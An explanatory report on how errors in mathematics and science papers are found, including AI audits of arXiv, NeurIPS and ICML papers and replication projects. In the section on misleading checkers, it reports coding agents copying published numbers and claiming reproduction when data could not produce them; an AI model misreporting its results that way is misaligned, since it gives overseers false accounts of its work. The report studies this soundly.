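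An error can also come to light when two results contradict each other, though the contradiction does not show which one is wrong. In the lecture slides *Univalent Foundations* (2014), Vladimir Voevodsky described a 1989 paper in which he and Mikhail Kapranov claimed to prove an idea of Alexander Grothendieck's connecting two classes of mathematical object. In October 1998, Carlos Simpson posted an argument implying that the paper's main result could not be true. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky continued to believe the theorem until autumn 2013.

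Voevodsky gave two reasons for the delay. Simpson had a counterexample but could not say where the proof went wrong, so the mistake might have been in the counterexample. The two authors also had strong reputations by then. Other mathematicians in the field had doubts and stopped using the result, but nobody challenged the authors. Anyone outside the field who looked up the theorem would have found a published proof and a disputed objection.

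Voevodsky's other example is stronger evidence that errors can survive use. From 1993, several groups studied one of his papers in seminars and used it in their research, and none of them noticed that a key lemma was false. He discovered the error himself in 1999 or 2000, while giving lectures at which Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. A weaker lemma was enough for every application, and he published a corrected argument in 2006. He concluded that a technical argument by a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it resembles arguments known to be correct.

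Experts sometimes find errors quickly. Soon after Spencer Bloch published an influential paper in 1986, Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma, which left almost all of the paper's claims without support. A new proof, made public in 1993, replaced Bloch's one paragraph with 30 pages of complex argument.

Brent describes a false theorem that came to light because someone built on it. In 2016, a refereed journal published a formula by Vassilev-Missana relating two functions that mathematicians use to study prime numbers. In 2021, Léo Agélas sent Brent a preprint that used the argument behind the formula and claimed to prove the much stronger generalised Riemann hypothesis. While trying to follow the preprint, Brent calculated both sides of the formula for one value and got about 1.2159 and 1.2230, so the formula was false. Agélas had extended it without noticing the error,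 which a short computer program could have detected.

More recently, errors have come to light when mathematicians formalise a proof, which means writing it in a formal language so that software called a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, can check every step. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández were formalising Norbert Roby's 1965 work on "divided powers", which play the role of xⁿ/n! in settings where division may be impossible. Roby's original construction turned out to contain a mistake. *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (2025) explains that divided powers are one of the many tools behind Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The mistake did not threaten the theorem, because Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had sketched another proof that avoids it. In the abstract of his 2025 talk *Formalizing Fermat*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a community project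 to formalise the theorem, listed holes in old mathematics among the unexpected consequences of formalisation.

| Result | Published | Error found | What exposed it | Fate of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem (Kempe) | 1879 | 1890 | Study of the proof | True, proved in 1976 |
| Dehn's lemma | 1910 | 1929 | Related research | True, proved in 1957 |
| Divided power construction (Roby) | 1965 | Reported in 2025 | Formalisation | True, by another proof |
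| Bloch's lemma | 1986 | Soon after | An expert in the same area | True, new proof in 1993 |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem | 1989 | 1998, accepted in 2013 | A conflicting result | False |
| Voevodsky's lemma | 1993 | 1999–2000 | Checking every step for lectures | False, but a weaker version was enough |
| Vassilev-Missana's formula | 2016 | 2021 | A numerical test, prompted by a later claim | False |

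None of these errors came to light through use alone. In Kneser's and Brent's cases, use of the result gave an expert a reason to examine the argument, but the expert still had to find the mistake. Significant errors remained in one of Brent's own papers for 21 years, although other authors had cited it several times.

### How many papers contain errors

Estimating how common errors are requires reading a set of papers closely, whether or not there is a reason to suspect them. George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, came close to doing this in his 84 reviews for *Mathematical Reviews*, which publishes short accounts of new papers. He was one of the few reviewers who read the papers carefully. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2022) went through Bergman's reviews and judged that 28 of the papers (a third) contained a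 serious error. In 11 of them (13 per cent of all 84), a stated result was wrong.

Eight of the first 51 reviews reported false results in the papers reviewed. In two of these papers, the theorems were false because they relied on other papers that Bergman had found to be wrong. This is direct evidence that mathematicians build on false theorems without noticing, though from a very small sample.

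Lamport acknowledges limits to these figures. Bergman reviewed papers in his own specialty, and Lamport had to judge from the reviews which mistakes were more than slips. When he classified the first 51 again about 25 years later, he was undecided about one and chose the classification that matched his earlier count. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), he also apologised for saying in talks that a third of published papers contain false theorems, when he should have said false theorems or proofs.

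The only much larger estimates are in *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025), which used AI models to review tens of thousands of papers and reported error rates from 3.6 per cent in geometric topology to 13.6 per cent in the history of mathematics. These numbers are hard to trust because the paper gives the error rate in category theory as both 0 and 6.1 per cent, and the total number of papers as both 37,000 and 65,000.

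*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026) describes a smaller test by Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, who checked the results himself. He used AI models to look for mistakes in a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him. They flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. Some were stated theorems that had counterexamples. In his own 2023 paper, the model found a mistake in a proof but assessed the theorem as still true. His co-author had told him about the same mistake a few months earlier.

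All five flags were correct, which suggests that the models raise few false alarms. As Castillo-Ramirez points out, this doesn't show how many mistakes the models missed. He values the flags mainly because they are quick to check. If a model shows him why a lemma fails when n = 2, he can confirm it in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

### Why corrections often stay private

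Published corrections are a poor guide to the number of errors. Joseph Grcar studied them in a 2013 article, and Lamport notes that Grcar said authors report few errors that way. Grcar wrote in his conclusion, quoted in the blog post *Errors in mathematics literature* (gaddeswarup, 2013), that mathematics has low correction rates but probably not lower error rates than other fields. He thought a culture of perfection might discourage mathematicians from discussing mistakes. As a result, he believed, they expect peer review to catch everything and neglect what happens after publication.

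Specialists often know about an error anyway. The same blog post quotes a complaint about "gray areas" in which experts know that some proofs are incomplete or partly wrong, but also know which statements they can safely use. Castillo-Ramirez likewise says that the paper stays unchanged while the correction becomes part of the community's folklore. That works for people who talk to the right colleagues, but a student, a researcher in another field or a computer program that searches the literature will find only the paper.

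Correcting a published error can take more effort than it seems to be worth. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed four errors from his own papers in a blog post, *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, partly, he wrote, because this was easier than submitting separate corrections to journals. None of the four affected a paper's main message. Students and colleagues had pointed them out, but a count of journal corrections would miss them.

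Some critics blame journals and authors more directly. In *Reliable Research Literature*, a 2007 letter to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, Cain accused some good journals of doing nothing about serious errors or obstructing important corrections. *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing* (2012), a long complaint arising from disputes of this kind, argues that journals should ultimately be responsible for the correctness of what they print. Both reflect personal grievances, so they cannot show how common such obstruction is.

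Bergman's reviews show that public criticism can have an effect. Two of the papers he later reviewed existed only to correct errors he had reported. Castillo-Ramirez would like a public record linked to each paper, showing which mistakes readers had reported, whether anyone had confirmed them, and whether the authors had fixed them.

### The MathArena search for counterexamples

The largest recent study with a clear method searched for errors in papers on arXiv, the site where mathematicians post their work, usually before peer review. Jasper Dekoninck, Tim Gehrunger and three colleagues published it in October 2026 as part of MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics. Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, summarised it in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026).

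The team asked GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, to extract each paper's main theorems and search for explicit counterexamples, or specific cases in which a theorem fails. After verification, each counterexample received one of three grades. In an "edge" case, the theorem is false as worded but the intended meaning is clear, as when a formula fails only for zero. A minor error has a simple fix, while a major error requires reworking a central claim.

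| Result | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 234 (35.7%) | 83 (60.6%) |
| Edge case | 183 (27.9%) | 30 (21.9%) |
| Minor error | 200 (30.5%) | 22 (16.1%) |
| Major error | 39 (5.9%) | 2 (1.5%) |

In the earlier period, the model found at least one counterexample in nearly two thirds of the papers, but a major error in only about 6 per cent. The later figure of 1.5 per cent amounts to only two papers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 5 per cent.

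Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall. At the earlier rate, about eight of the 137 papers would have had a major error, and the probability of finding two or fewer would be only 1–2%. Minor errors also fell by almost half, and that fall is more reliable because it is based on larger numbers.

Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation for the drop from 5.9 to 1.5 per cent is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. By the later period, more than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged AI use, and many colleagues have told him that they now check drafts this way. To account for the whole drop, authors would have had to catch and fix about three quarters of the major errors before posting. That is possible, since not everyone who uses AI says so, but the practice would have had to spread very quickly.

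If he is right, real errors have probably fallen by a smaller proportion than detected ones. Suppose that 10 papers in every 100 have a false main theorem and that the model can find six of them. If half the authors run the same model first and fix what it finds, the detected rate halves from 6 to 3 per cent. The real rate falls only from 10 to 7 per cent, because the four errors that the model cannot detect remain.

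Gehrunger also suggests that more of the recent papers are partly AI-generated, and that a model may find it harder to spot errors in an AI-generated argument. This is less of a worry because the team did not ask the model to judge proofs, and a counterexample refutes a false theorem however persuasive its proof looks. Still, a theorem that an AI system helped to write may already have survived the easy tests, so any remaining counterexample would be hard to find. The two groups of papers may also have differed in subject. Comparing papers with and without acknowledged AI use, within the same fields and months, would help to separate these explanations.

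The method checks only main theorems, so it can miss a false lemma like Voevodsky's. It cannot detect a wrong proof of a true theorem, such as Kempe's or Dehn's, because no counterexample exists. It can also miss a false theorem if the counterexamples are very large or complicated, or if the theorem is that some object exists, since one failed attempt to find the object does not disprove the theorem. The 6 per cent is therefore an estimate of the share of papers with a badly false main theorem that this model could refute. The share with a seriously wrong proof could be much higher.

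### Whether important theorems are right anyway

Many mathematicians are relaxed about flawed proofs because they expect important theorems to be true regardless. In his talk *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (2026), Buzzard said of Fermat's Last Theorem, "Everyone knows the proof is fine." He admitted that part of him just wanted to check it, but told the audience not to take that reason too seriously.

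This confidence is reasonable because an error in a proof doesn't affect the other evidence for the theorem. Mathematicians usually believe a statement before they can prove it, because it holds in every example they have tried and fits with other things they know. An important theorem also has many consequences, and if it were false, one of them would probably contradict something well established.

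However, a false statement can agree with the available examples for decades. In 1897, Franz Mertens conjectured from numerical evidence that a certain running total, taken over the whole numbers up to x, never exceeds the square root of x. He did not claim a proof, and Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture only in 1985.

The cases in the table of errors give the view mixed support. Kempe, Dehn, Roby and Bloch had stated something true. Voevodsky's lemma was false, but the theorems that depended on it still held. Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem was wrong, even though two able mathematicians had considered the main objection and many others had reason to care about the subject.

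These cases also make the view look stronger than it is, because a theorem becomes important partly by being right. Researchers stopped using Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem after Simpson's paper. If the theorem had been true, it might by now have led to many other results and be considered important. A fair test would select theorems when they first appear and follow all of them.

The record looks worse for ordinary papers. In Lamport's count, 11 of the 28 papers with errors (39 per cent) had a false result. It is reasonable to expect that someone will repair a gap in the proof of a famous theorem, but much less safe to expect this for an unremarkable paper in ring theory, which fewer people would try to repair.

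A wrong proof of a true theorem can also do harm, because other researchers may borrow its method and reach a false result. A correct proof can take decades to find. One came 28 years after Kneser noticed the gap in the proof of Dehn's lemma, and another 86 years after Heawood's paper on the four-colour theorem. Until then, any theorem that depended on either statement was conditional, whether or not its author said so.

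### What a proof assistant guarantees

A proof assistant removes the need to trust the author's reasoning. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. If the kernel works correctly and accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses. Neither a reputation like Voevodsky's nor the length of the argument affects the check.

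In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem checked this way. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, its Claude model worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. The final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems and only Lean's three standard axioms. Buzzard compiled and checked the code himself, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The theorem was already known to be true, and the Lean proof adds a different kind of evidence for it.

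A proof assistant cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone formalises Fermat's Last Theorem but forgets to require that the numbers be positive. The statement is then false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. This mistake is harmless, since nobody will be able to prove the statement and the error will soon be obvious. A mistake that makes a statement trivially true is more dangerous. A theorem about "every even prime number greater than 2" is easy to prove whatever it claims, because no such number exists. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might mistake it for a meaningful result.

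This risk is small for Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement takes one line and mentions only whole numbers and powers, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that it matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The difficult definitions appear only in the proof. If Claude had formalised one of them wrongly but still reached the final statement with valid steps, the theorem would still be proved.

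The risk is greater when the theorem is about complicated objects. In April 2026, Buzzard described asking an AI to formalise the definition of Hilbert modular forms, which he needed for his own project. The first attempt was wrong, the second less wrong and the third nearly right. A theorem about the first version could have had a correct formal proof without being about Hilbert modular forms. It took a specialist to see the difference, so someone still has to read the definition carefully, although it is far shorter than a proof.

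Even simple formal statements need checking. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a benchmark of 68 open problems, with 50 formal statements taken from an existing Google project and the other 18 written by AI. Epoch AI said the 18 were fairly simple and had passed an initial review, but warned that they might still contain errors.

Users also have to check which axioms a proof relies on. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits used a bug outside Lean's kernel, since fixed, to make an absurd proof look valid.

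A theorem can be formalised without anyone checking the paper that announced it. Claude followed a later, simplified version of Wiles's proof, so its success does not show that everything Wiles published is correct, let alone the older papers he relied on. A formal proof can also avoid a mistake like Roby's without correcting it in print, so later readers may still come across it. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to use the theorem, but it matters to someone who wants to borrow the method, unless the people who formalised the theorem also report what they had to change.

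The cost of formalising older work has been falling quickly. Buzzard said in April 2026 that a team at Meta had used AI to formalise a 700-page textbook in a week for about $100,000. He could not then see a way to formalise all of Fermat's Last Theorem by 2029, but Claude did it five months later. He now expects such tools to root out errors in the existing literature. The MathArena results suggest that much of this work would be tedious, since more than a quarter of the earlier papers had a main theorem that was false only in its literal wording. A reader would understand what the author meant, but Lean would reject any attempted proof until someone corrected the statement.

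## What is found when many papers are checked at once

Most of the errors described so far were found because somebody had a reason to examine one particular paper, so they can't be used to estimate how many errors remain in papers that nobody had a reason to examine. That estimate requires an *audit*, a check of papers chosen by a rule fixed in advance, ideally at random. Audits used to be rare and small because people needed days or weeks to check each paper, but since 2025 AI systems have greatly reduced the work that some kinds require.

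### Replications by people

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* is the broadest audit to use new evidence. It was part of SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The 1,500 eligible papers were published in 54 well-known journals from 2009 to 2018, and the researchers completed replications for 164, or 11 per cent. Which papers were replicated depended on feasibility, and psychology's share rose as a result, from 25 per cent of the eligible papers to 35 per cent of those replicated. The 164 papers are still closer to a random sample than papers that researchers choose to replicate one at a time.

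The teams tested 274 claims from these papers, and 151 (55.1 per cent) had statistically significant results in the original direction. Some papers contributed several claims, and the figure is 49.3 per cent if every paper counts equally. Roughly one in eleven replications found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

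These rates depend on the criterion for success, and the project's 13 criteria gave rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. Suppose a large replication of the walking study finds a gain of 1.5 points, give or take one point. The replication succeeds by the usual test because the gain is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. But it fails if the original result must lie within the replication's range, because the original gain was four points and the new range is 0.5 to 2.5. This second kind of test gave the lowest rate. The highest came from pooling the old and new results and checking whether an effect remained, which is a lenient test because the pooled data include the original result.

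A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was wrong. The replications had a median power of 99.6 per cent, but this is the chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. A study with that chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 has only about a 44 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, so it would miss a real effect of that smaller size more often than not.

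The replicators may also have changed something that mattered. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that showed people material about President Obama. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on what the original was meant to study. Some decline was to be expected anyway, because the project selected only positive results, some of which luck will have enlarged. Alongi and colleagues point out that even two matching estimates may reflect the same mistake made twice.

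Alongi and colleagues describe a similar but smaller project in biomedicine, a 2021 effort to replicate preclinical cancer research, which is laboratory and animal work done before trials in patients. The median effect in the replications was 85 per cent smaller than the original. Judged across five criteria, 40 per cent of 97 positive effects replicated, compared with 80 per cent of 15 null results, where the original study had reported no effect. Null results therefore held up better than positive ones, as one would expect if journals favour positive results that arose by chance. However, the 80 per cent figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 15 results.

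Reanalysis needs no new participants or animals, so researchers can cover more papers with it. The Institute for Replication organises this work in economics and political science. Its researchers examine a paper's data and code, run the code step by step, and discuss problems with the original authors before classifying the result. The process is still slow. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that teams in the institute's 2026 mass reanalysis spent an average of 13 active days on each article, even though they had the authors' data and code.

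### Coding agents that repeat an analysis

A coding agent is an AI model that can read files and write and run programs, which is most of what those teams do. Three studies from 2026 gave agents progressively less to work with.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested AI coding agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, supplying both the data and the original code. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, got 93.4 per cent of the tasks right, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3, got 62.1 per cent. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0 per cent of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8 per cent. Much of the gap came from archives with missing packages and file paths that worked only on the author's computer. Claude Code fixed these problems every time.

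The 93.4 per cent measures the agent's performance, not the reproducibility of the literature. Alizadeh and colleagues had run the code by hand three times and kept only results that came out the same each time, apart from ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. The figure shows that a machine can now do this work when the materials are complete, but Miske and colleagues found that most papers' materials are incomplete.

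*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 48 papers that the Institute for Replication had already classed as fully reproducible. The agents received the original data and a description of the methods, with all the results removed, and had to write the analysis from scratch. They did not see the original code, so they could not simply repeat any mistakes in it. The three best agents produced coefficients with the same sign as the published ones about 85 to 91 per cent of the time. The best agent came within the original margin of error for over 80 per cent of coefficients.

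The numbers differed most often because the paper had not described its methods fully or correctly, and less often because the agent had made a mistake. A faulty description is itself a defect, since a reader relying on the paper would make the same wrong guess as the agent. A mismatch is therefore a reason to compare the paper with the code, but it does not by itself show that either is wrong.

In finance, Gao and Xiao studied 324 papers that reuse the same 13 natural experiments, events such as a new trading rule that affects some firms but not similar ones. They usually had neither the code nor the data, so for all but eight papers, agents had to rebuild the data from commercial and public databases. The agents then reproduced the main estimate and re-estimated it under every combination of the choices most likely to matter, such as the sample, the control variables or the definition of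 the outcome. This is called a multiverse analysis, and the median paper had 192 versions of the estimate.

The agents reproduced 42 per cent of the main estimates. On average, 25 per cent of the alternative versions supported the published claim, meaning that the estimate had the same sign as the published one and a p-value below 0.10. Nearly a quarter of the claims were not supported by any alternative version. The sign matched in 68 per cent of versions, whatever the p-value.

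These low rates result partly from the method. Databases change over the years, and 77 papers required a substitute for at least one original source. Agents reproduced the main estimate 46 percentage points more often when they could find the authors' own materials. Other agents and automatic scripts checked each step, but Gao and Xiao accept that some mistakes will have got through. They also chose papers because they shared an experiment, so the results do not describe finance in general.

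When agents reproduced a claim and could identify the paper's own specification, that specification supported the claim in 81 per cent of cases. Changing one choice lowered this to 64 per cent, and changing three or more lowered it to 47 per cent. Published versions therefore tend to support the claim more often than similar versions do. Authors did not discuss 42 per cent of the choices that the agents considered most threatening to the claim. Gao and Xiao don't think a sound study's claim must hold in every version, because some defensible choices add noise or measure something slightly different.

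### Searching papers for errors

Other projects look for mistakes without repeating the whole analysis. They resemble the MathArena search for counterexamples but cover formulas, code and study design.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) used GPT-5 to read published papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences, and from a journal in the same field. One model listed objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a miscalculation, and a second checked the list for false alarms. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, an article on the Chinese site ifeng, reports at least one flagged error in 99.2 per cent of papers and an average of 4.7 per paper. Just over half of the flagged errors were in mathematics and formulas.

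Human experts examined 316 of the flags and confirmed 263, or 83.2 per cent. At that rate an average paper receives about 0.8 false flags, so the 99.2 per cent figure does not show how many papers contain a real mistake. Most of the real mistakes are also harmless. A better measure is the share of papers with at least one error that might affect how a reader interprets the results, reported as 30.8 per cent for NeurIPS and 23.8 per cent for ICLR. The checker missed about four in ten real errors, which tends to make these shares too low.

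The average number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Authors may have become less careful, but longer papers with more appendices would also contain more errors.

The best-documented audit of code is *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, which examined 100 empirical papers drawn at random from NeurIPS 2025. An AI agent compared the papers' claims with their code and reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve, including 388 that it rated as medium or high severity. Many of the discrepancies concerned missing code or a method that differed from the paper's description, and others were bugs or serious methodological problems. Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 of the discrepancies and judged two to be wrong and another ten to be correct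 but trivial. Only 8 per cent of papers had code that the agent could find for every result it tried to trace.

In July 2026 SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, published a third audit, covering all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML, another major machine-learning conference. These were the top 0.7 per cent of nearly 24,000 submissions. Agents downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with the text. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), from the technology outlet 机器之心, the agents completed full runs for 105 papers and reproduced more than 40 per cent of the claims in 34 papers, but more than 80 per cent in only eight.

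Of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, eight largely reproduced. That is 9 per cent, or 8 per cent with a different denominator. The other papers were not necessarily false, since some experiments had not run, had stopped early or needed better hardware. The median paper had 28 to 30 per cent of its claims reproduced, or 42 to 50 per cent with those experiments left out. Four papers depended on AI models that their owners had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those results exactly.

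Some discrepancies were more serious. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77 per cent of a model's parameters, but the version its authors released trained 6.31 per cent. Neither account gives a false-alarm rate or mentions people confirming the failures. SAI also has a commercial interest in showing that papers need this kind of review.

The model-sharing site Hugging Face and the paper-discussion site AlphaXiv organised a larger and looser effort on papers from the same conference. They instructed coding agents to identify each paper's major claims and log every attempt to reproduce them (Hugging Face, *Reproducing ICML 2026*). Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants covered 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 per cent of the papers and at least one falsified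 or contested claim in 23 per cent. Only 266 papers, or 12 per cent, reproduced in full.

Independent teams reached conflicting results for 242 papers. At least one team in each conflict must have made a mistake or tested something different, and some teams ran the experiments on a smaller scale than the original. These conflicts are a reason to be cautious about the single-run audits.

A study led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California measured how well large language models find known errors in medical papers. The Russian science magazine N + 1 reported the results in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026). The team tested 15 models on papers from an older experiment with 607 human reviewers, and on randomised trials from 2026 with the same 14 types of methodological error. Claude Opus 5.5 did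 best among the models, which found between 53 and 99 per cent of the errors on average, compared with about 27 per cent for the human reviewers.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to people. A reviewer who has found two fatal flaws already has reason to reject a paper and may not list the rest. The judges were AI models from the same company as the winner. The report gives no false-alarm rate, and a model that raised every possible objection to every trial would score very well on this test. The study shows that models can recognise these errors, but it does not estimate how many published trials contain them.

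Scores on tests of how well AI finds errors in papers vary with the papers and errors used. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the best of several models and paid services found 71 of 100 errors planted in ten papers, and the worst found 30. The original papers had faults of their own, so nobody knows how many of the comments about anything other than the planted errors were correct. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) used policy papers with one error each and found that the best models' detection rate had risen from about 30 per cent to 99 per cent in eighteen months. Even results from early 2026 may therefore understate what current models can find.

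| Project | Papers | Main result | Wrong flags | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Err Is Human* | Published machine-learning papers | 4.7 flags per paper | 16.8% | Experts, 316 flags |
| Iversen and colleagues | 100 at random from NeurIPS 2025 | 609 discrepancies in 87 papers | 1.7%, or 10.0% with trivial ones | 11 researchers, 120 flags |
| SAI, in 机器之心 | 168 ICML 2026 oral papers | 8 papers with over 80% of claims reproduced | Not given | None reported |
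| Hugging Face and AlphaXiv, in Abid | 2,226 ICML 2026 papers | 23% with a falsified or contested claim | Not given, but 242 papers had conflicting results | Automated judge |
| Rust's team, in Гоменюк | Clinical trials with known errors | 53–99% of errors found | Not given | AI judges |

### What machines can check without new data

An agent with a paper's data and code can compare the code with the paper's description, check whether the arithmetic is correct and the numbers are consistent, and try other defensible analyses.

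Chance results, well-fabricated data and false generalisations can pass all of these checks, whether a person or a machine does the checking. Detecting them usually requires testing new participants, which is why 164 papers is a large number for SCORE. In machine learning, 2,226 papers could be checked in 19 days because the checks didn't need new participants.

Machine learning is partly an exception, because its experiments run on computers and an agent can repeat the whole experiment, but cost is still a limit. 机器之心 reports that SAI used public cloud prices to estimate a median cost of about $8,900 for fully rerunning an ICML oral paper. Seventeen papers would cost over $100,000 each, and one nearly $2.2 million.

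AI checkers can also be misled, as Ananya (2026) reported for Science News in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. Alizadeh and colleagues measured one form of this problem. When Claude Code had only the data and code for the ten impossible tasks, it correctly reported every time that the result could not be reproduced. When it could also read the paper, it did so in 63 per cent of attempts, because it tended to supply the published number instead. Small changes in the wording of the instructions could also push agents to search for an analysis that matched the paper. Kohler and colleagues had seen agents copy published results in early versions of their system, so they hid the results and audited what the agents opened.

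Such agents are least reliable when a paper gives a number that its materials can't produce, which is when a check matters most. Hiding the published results from them removes much of this problem, but a tool that reviews a manuscript has to see those results.

Overall review scores can also be inconsistent. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which the most consistent model gave a paper the same score in all ten attempts only 56.5 per cent of the time. Flagging specific problems is more useful because people can check them quickly, as Castillo-Ramirez did in mathematics.

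### How many of the defects were already known

No study appears to have measured how many of the defects found in these audits had already been reported publicly. That number would show most directly how many defects researchers miss when they use published papers in their later work.

The machine-learning audits came too early to show what later users of the papers would find. SAI checked the ICML papers in the month of the conference, and NeurIPS 2025 took place only last December. The field also has few places to publish such findings. *Position* (2025) argues that machine-learning conferences accept misleading and incorrect papers and should create a track for refutations. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), now an official track at NeurIPS, accepted 16 papers this year.

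SCORE's results allow a rough calculation for older research, similar to Ioannidis's estimate of unchallenged errors. If half of all psychology findings would fail to replicate and 5 per cent have been tested, the most that Röseler and colleagues' estimate allows, then even if every test failed, nine in ten of the findings that would fail have no published failed replication. Some of those findings will be true, since a replication can fail for other reasons, and critics may have questioned others without repeating the study.

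Data can also be wrong after decades of use. 程 describes how Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, was using AI to predict boiling points when the predictions conflicted with a 75-year-old chemical database. Pios first suspected the model, then traced the database's value to its original source and found that the database was wrong. Further checks found another error, in a measurement about a century old that chemists had treated as authoritative.

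Researchers could take the confirmed defects from an audit of ten-year-old papers and check what share had appeared in corrections, published comments, citing papers or reports on code-sharing sites before the audit began.

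## Scrutiny per paper as research output grows

Experts are more likely to notice the defects that audits find when they have more time for each paper. *Scrutiny per paper* is the expert time spent reading and checking papers, divided by the number of papers. Growth affects scrutiny before and after publication differently. Journal editors normally want at least two reports on a paper before accepting it, so even an obscure paper gets some careful reading before publication, but there is no minimum afterwards.

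Suppose that the number of papers published grows by 5 per cent a year and the number of active researchers by 3 per cent, and that each researcher spends the same number of hours a year reading. After 20 years there are 2.65 times as many papers but only 1.81 times as many hours, so the time per paper has fallen by about a third:

(1.03 ÷ 1.05)²⁰ ≈ 0.68

The result depends on a small gap between two growth rates, and nobody knows either rate precisely.

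### Measured growth in papers and researchers

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, fitted one growth model to publication counts from four databases, because each covers different journals and periods. They found that the literature has grown by an average of 4.10 per cent a year since the seventeenth century, and by 5.08 per cent a year since 1952, enough to double it every 14 years. The counts from Web of Science and Scopus include every type of document, not just research articles.

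The number of researchers has also grown faster than in the example. *The Memory of Science* (2016) puts the increase at 4 to 6 per cent a year between 1997 and 2012.

More recently, publishing has sped up. *The strain on scientific publishing* (Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues, 2024) counted about 1.92 million articles in 2016 and 2.82 million in 2022, in journals that both Scopus and Web of Science index. The paper gives the growth as about 5.6 per cent a year, but a rise of 47 per cent in six years is 6.6 per cent a year. Five publishers produced more than 70 per cent of the increase. MDPI, an open-access publisher that charges authors a fee for each article, produced 27 per cent on its own.

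| Growth in papers per year | Growth in researchers per year | Change in time per paper after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the example) | 3% (the example) | −32% |
| 5.08% (rate since 1952) | 4% | −19% |
| 5.08% | 6% | +19% |
| 6.6% (rate from 2016 to 2022) | 4% | −39% |
| 6.6% | 6% | −11% |

The growth rates come from different periods, and the last two rows apply growth from six unusual years to two decades, so these figures are not forecasts. With measured rates instead of invented ones, it isn't certain that average scrutiny per paper has fallen.

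Hanson and colleagues conclude that the publishing workload per scientist has risen dramatically. They found that the number of articles had grown faster than both the number of new PhDs and an estimate of the total hours that researchers work worldwide.

Studies that divide the credit for each paper among its authors, however, find no rise in output per person. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, divided credit equally among the authors of each computer science paper on arXiv. The average author's share fell from 0.58 papers a year in 2010–2012 to 0.50 in 2023–2025. Nearly all the growth in papers therefore came from growth in the number of active authors, which rose from 1.7 to about two per paper. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, followed more than 200,000 early-career researchers at Western institutions in five fields. Recent cohorts appear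 on more papers than earlier ones did, but their output per person is stable or falling when credit is divided among co-authors.

The change is larger in astronomy. According to *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026), the number of papers per author fell from over two in the nineteenth century to 0.3 in 2025. The number of pages per author peaked at about eight in 1977 and has since halved, so if astronomers divided the year's output among themselves for checking, each would have about four pages to read.

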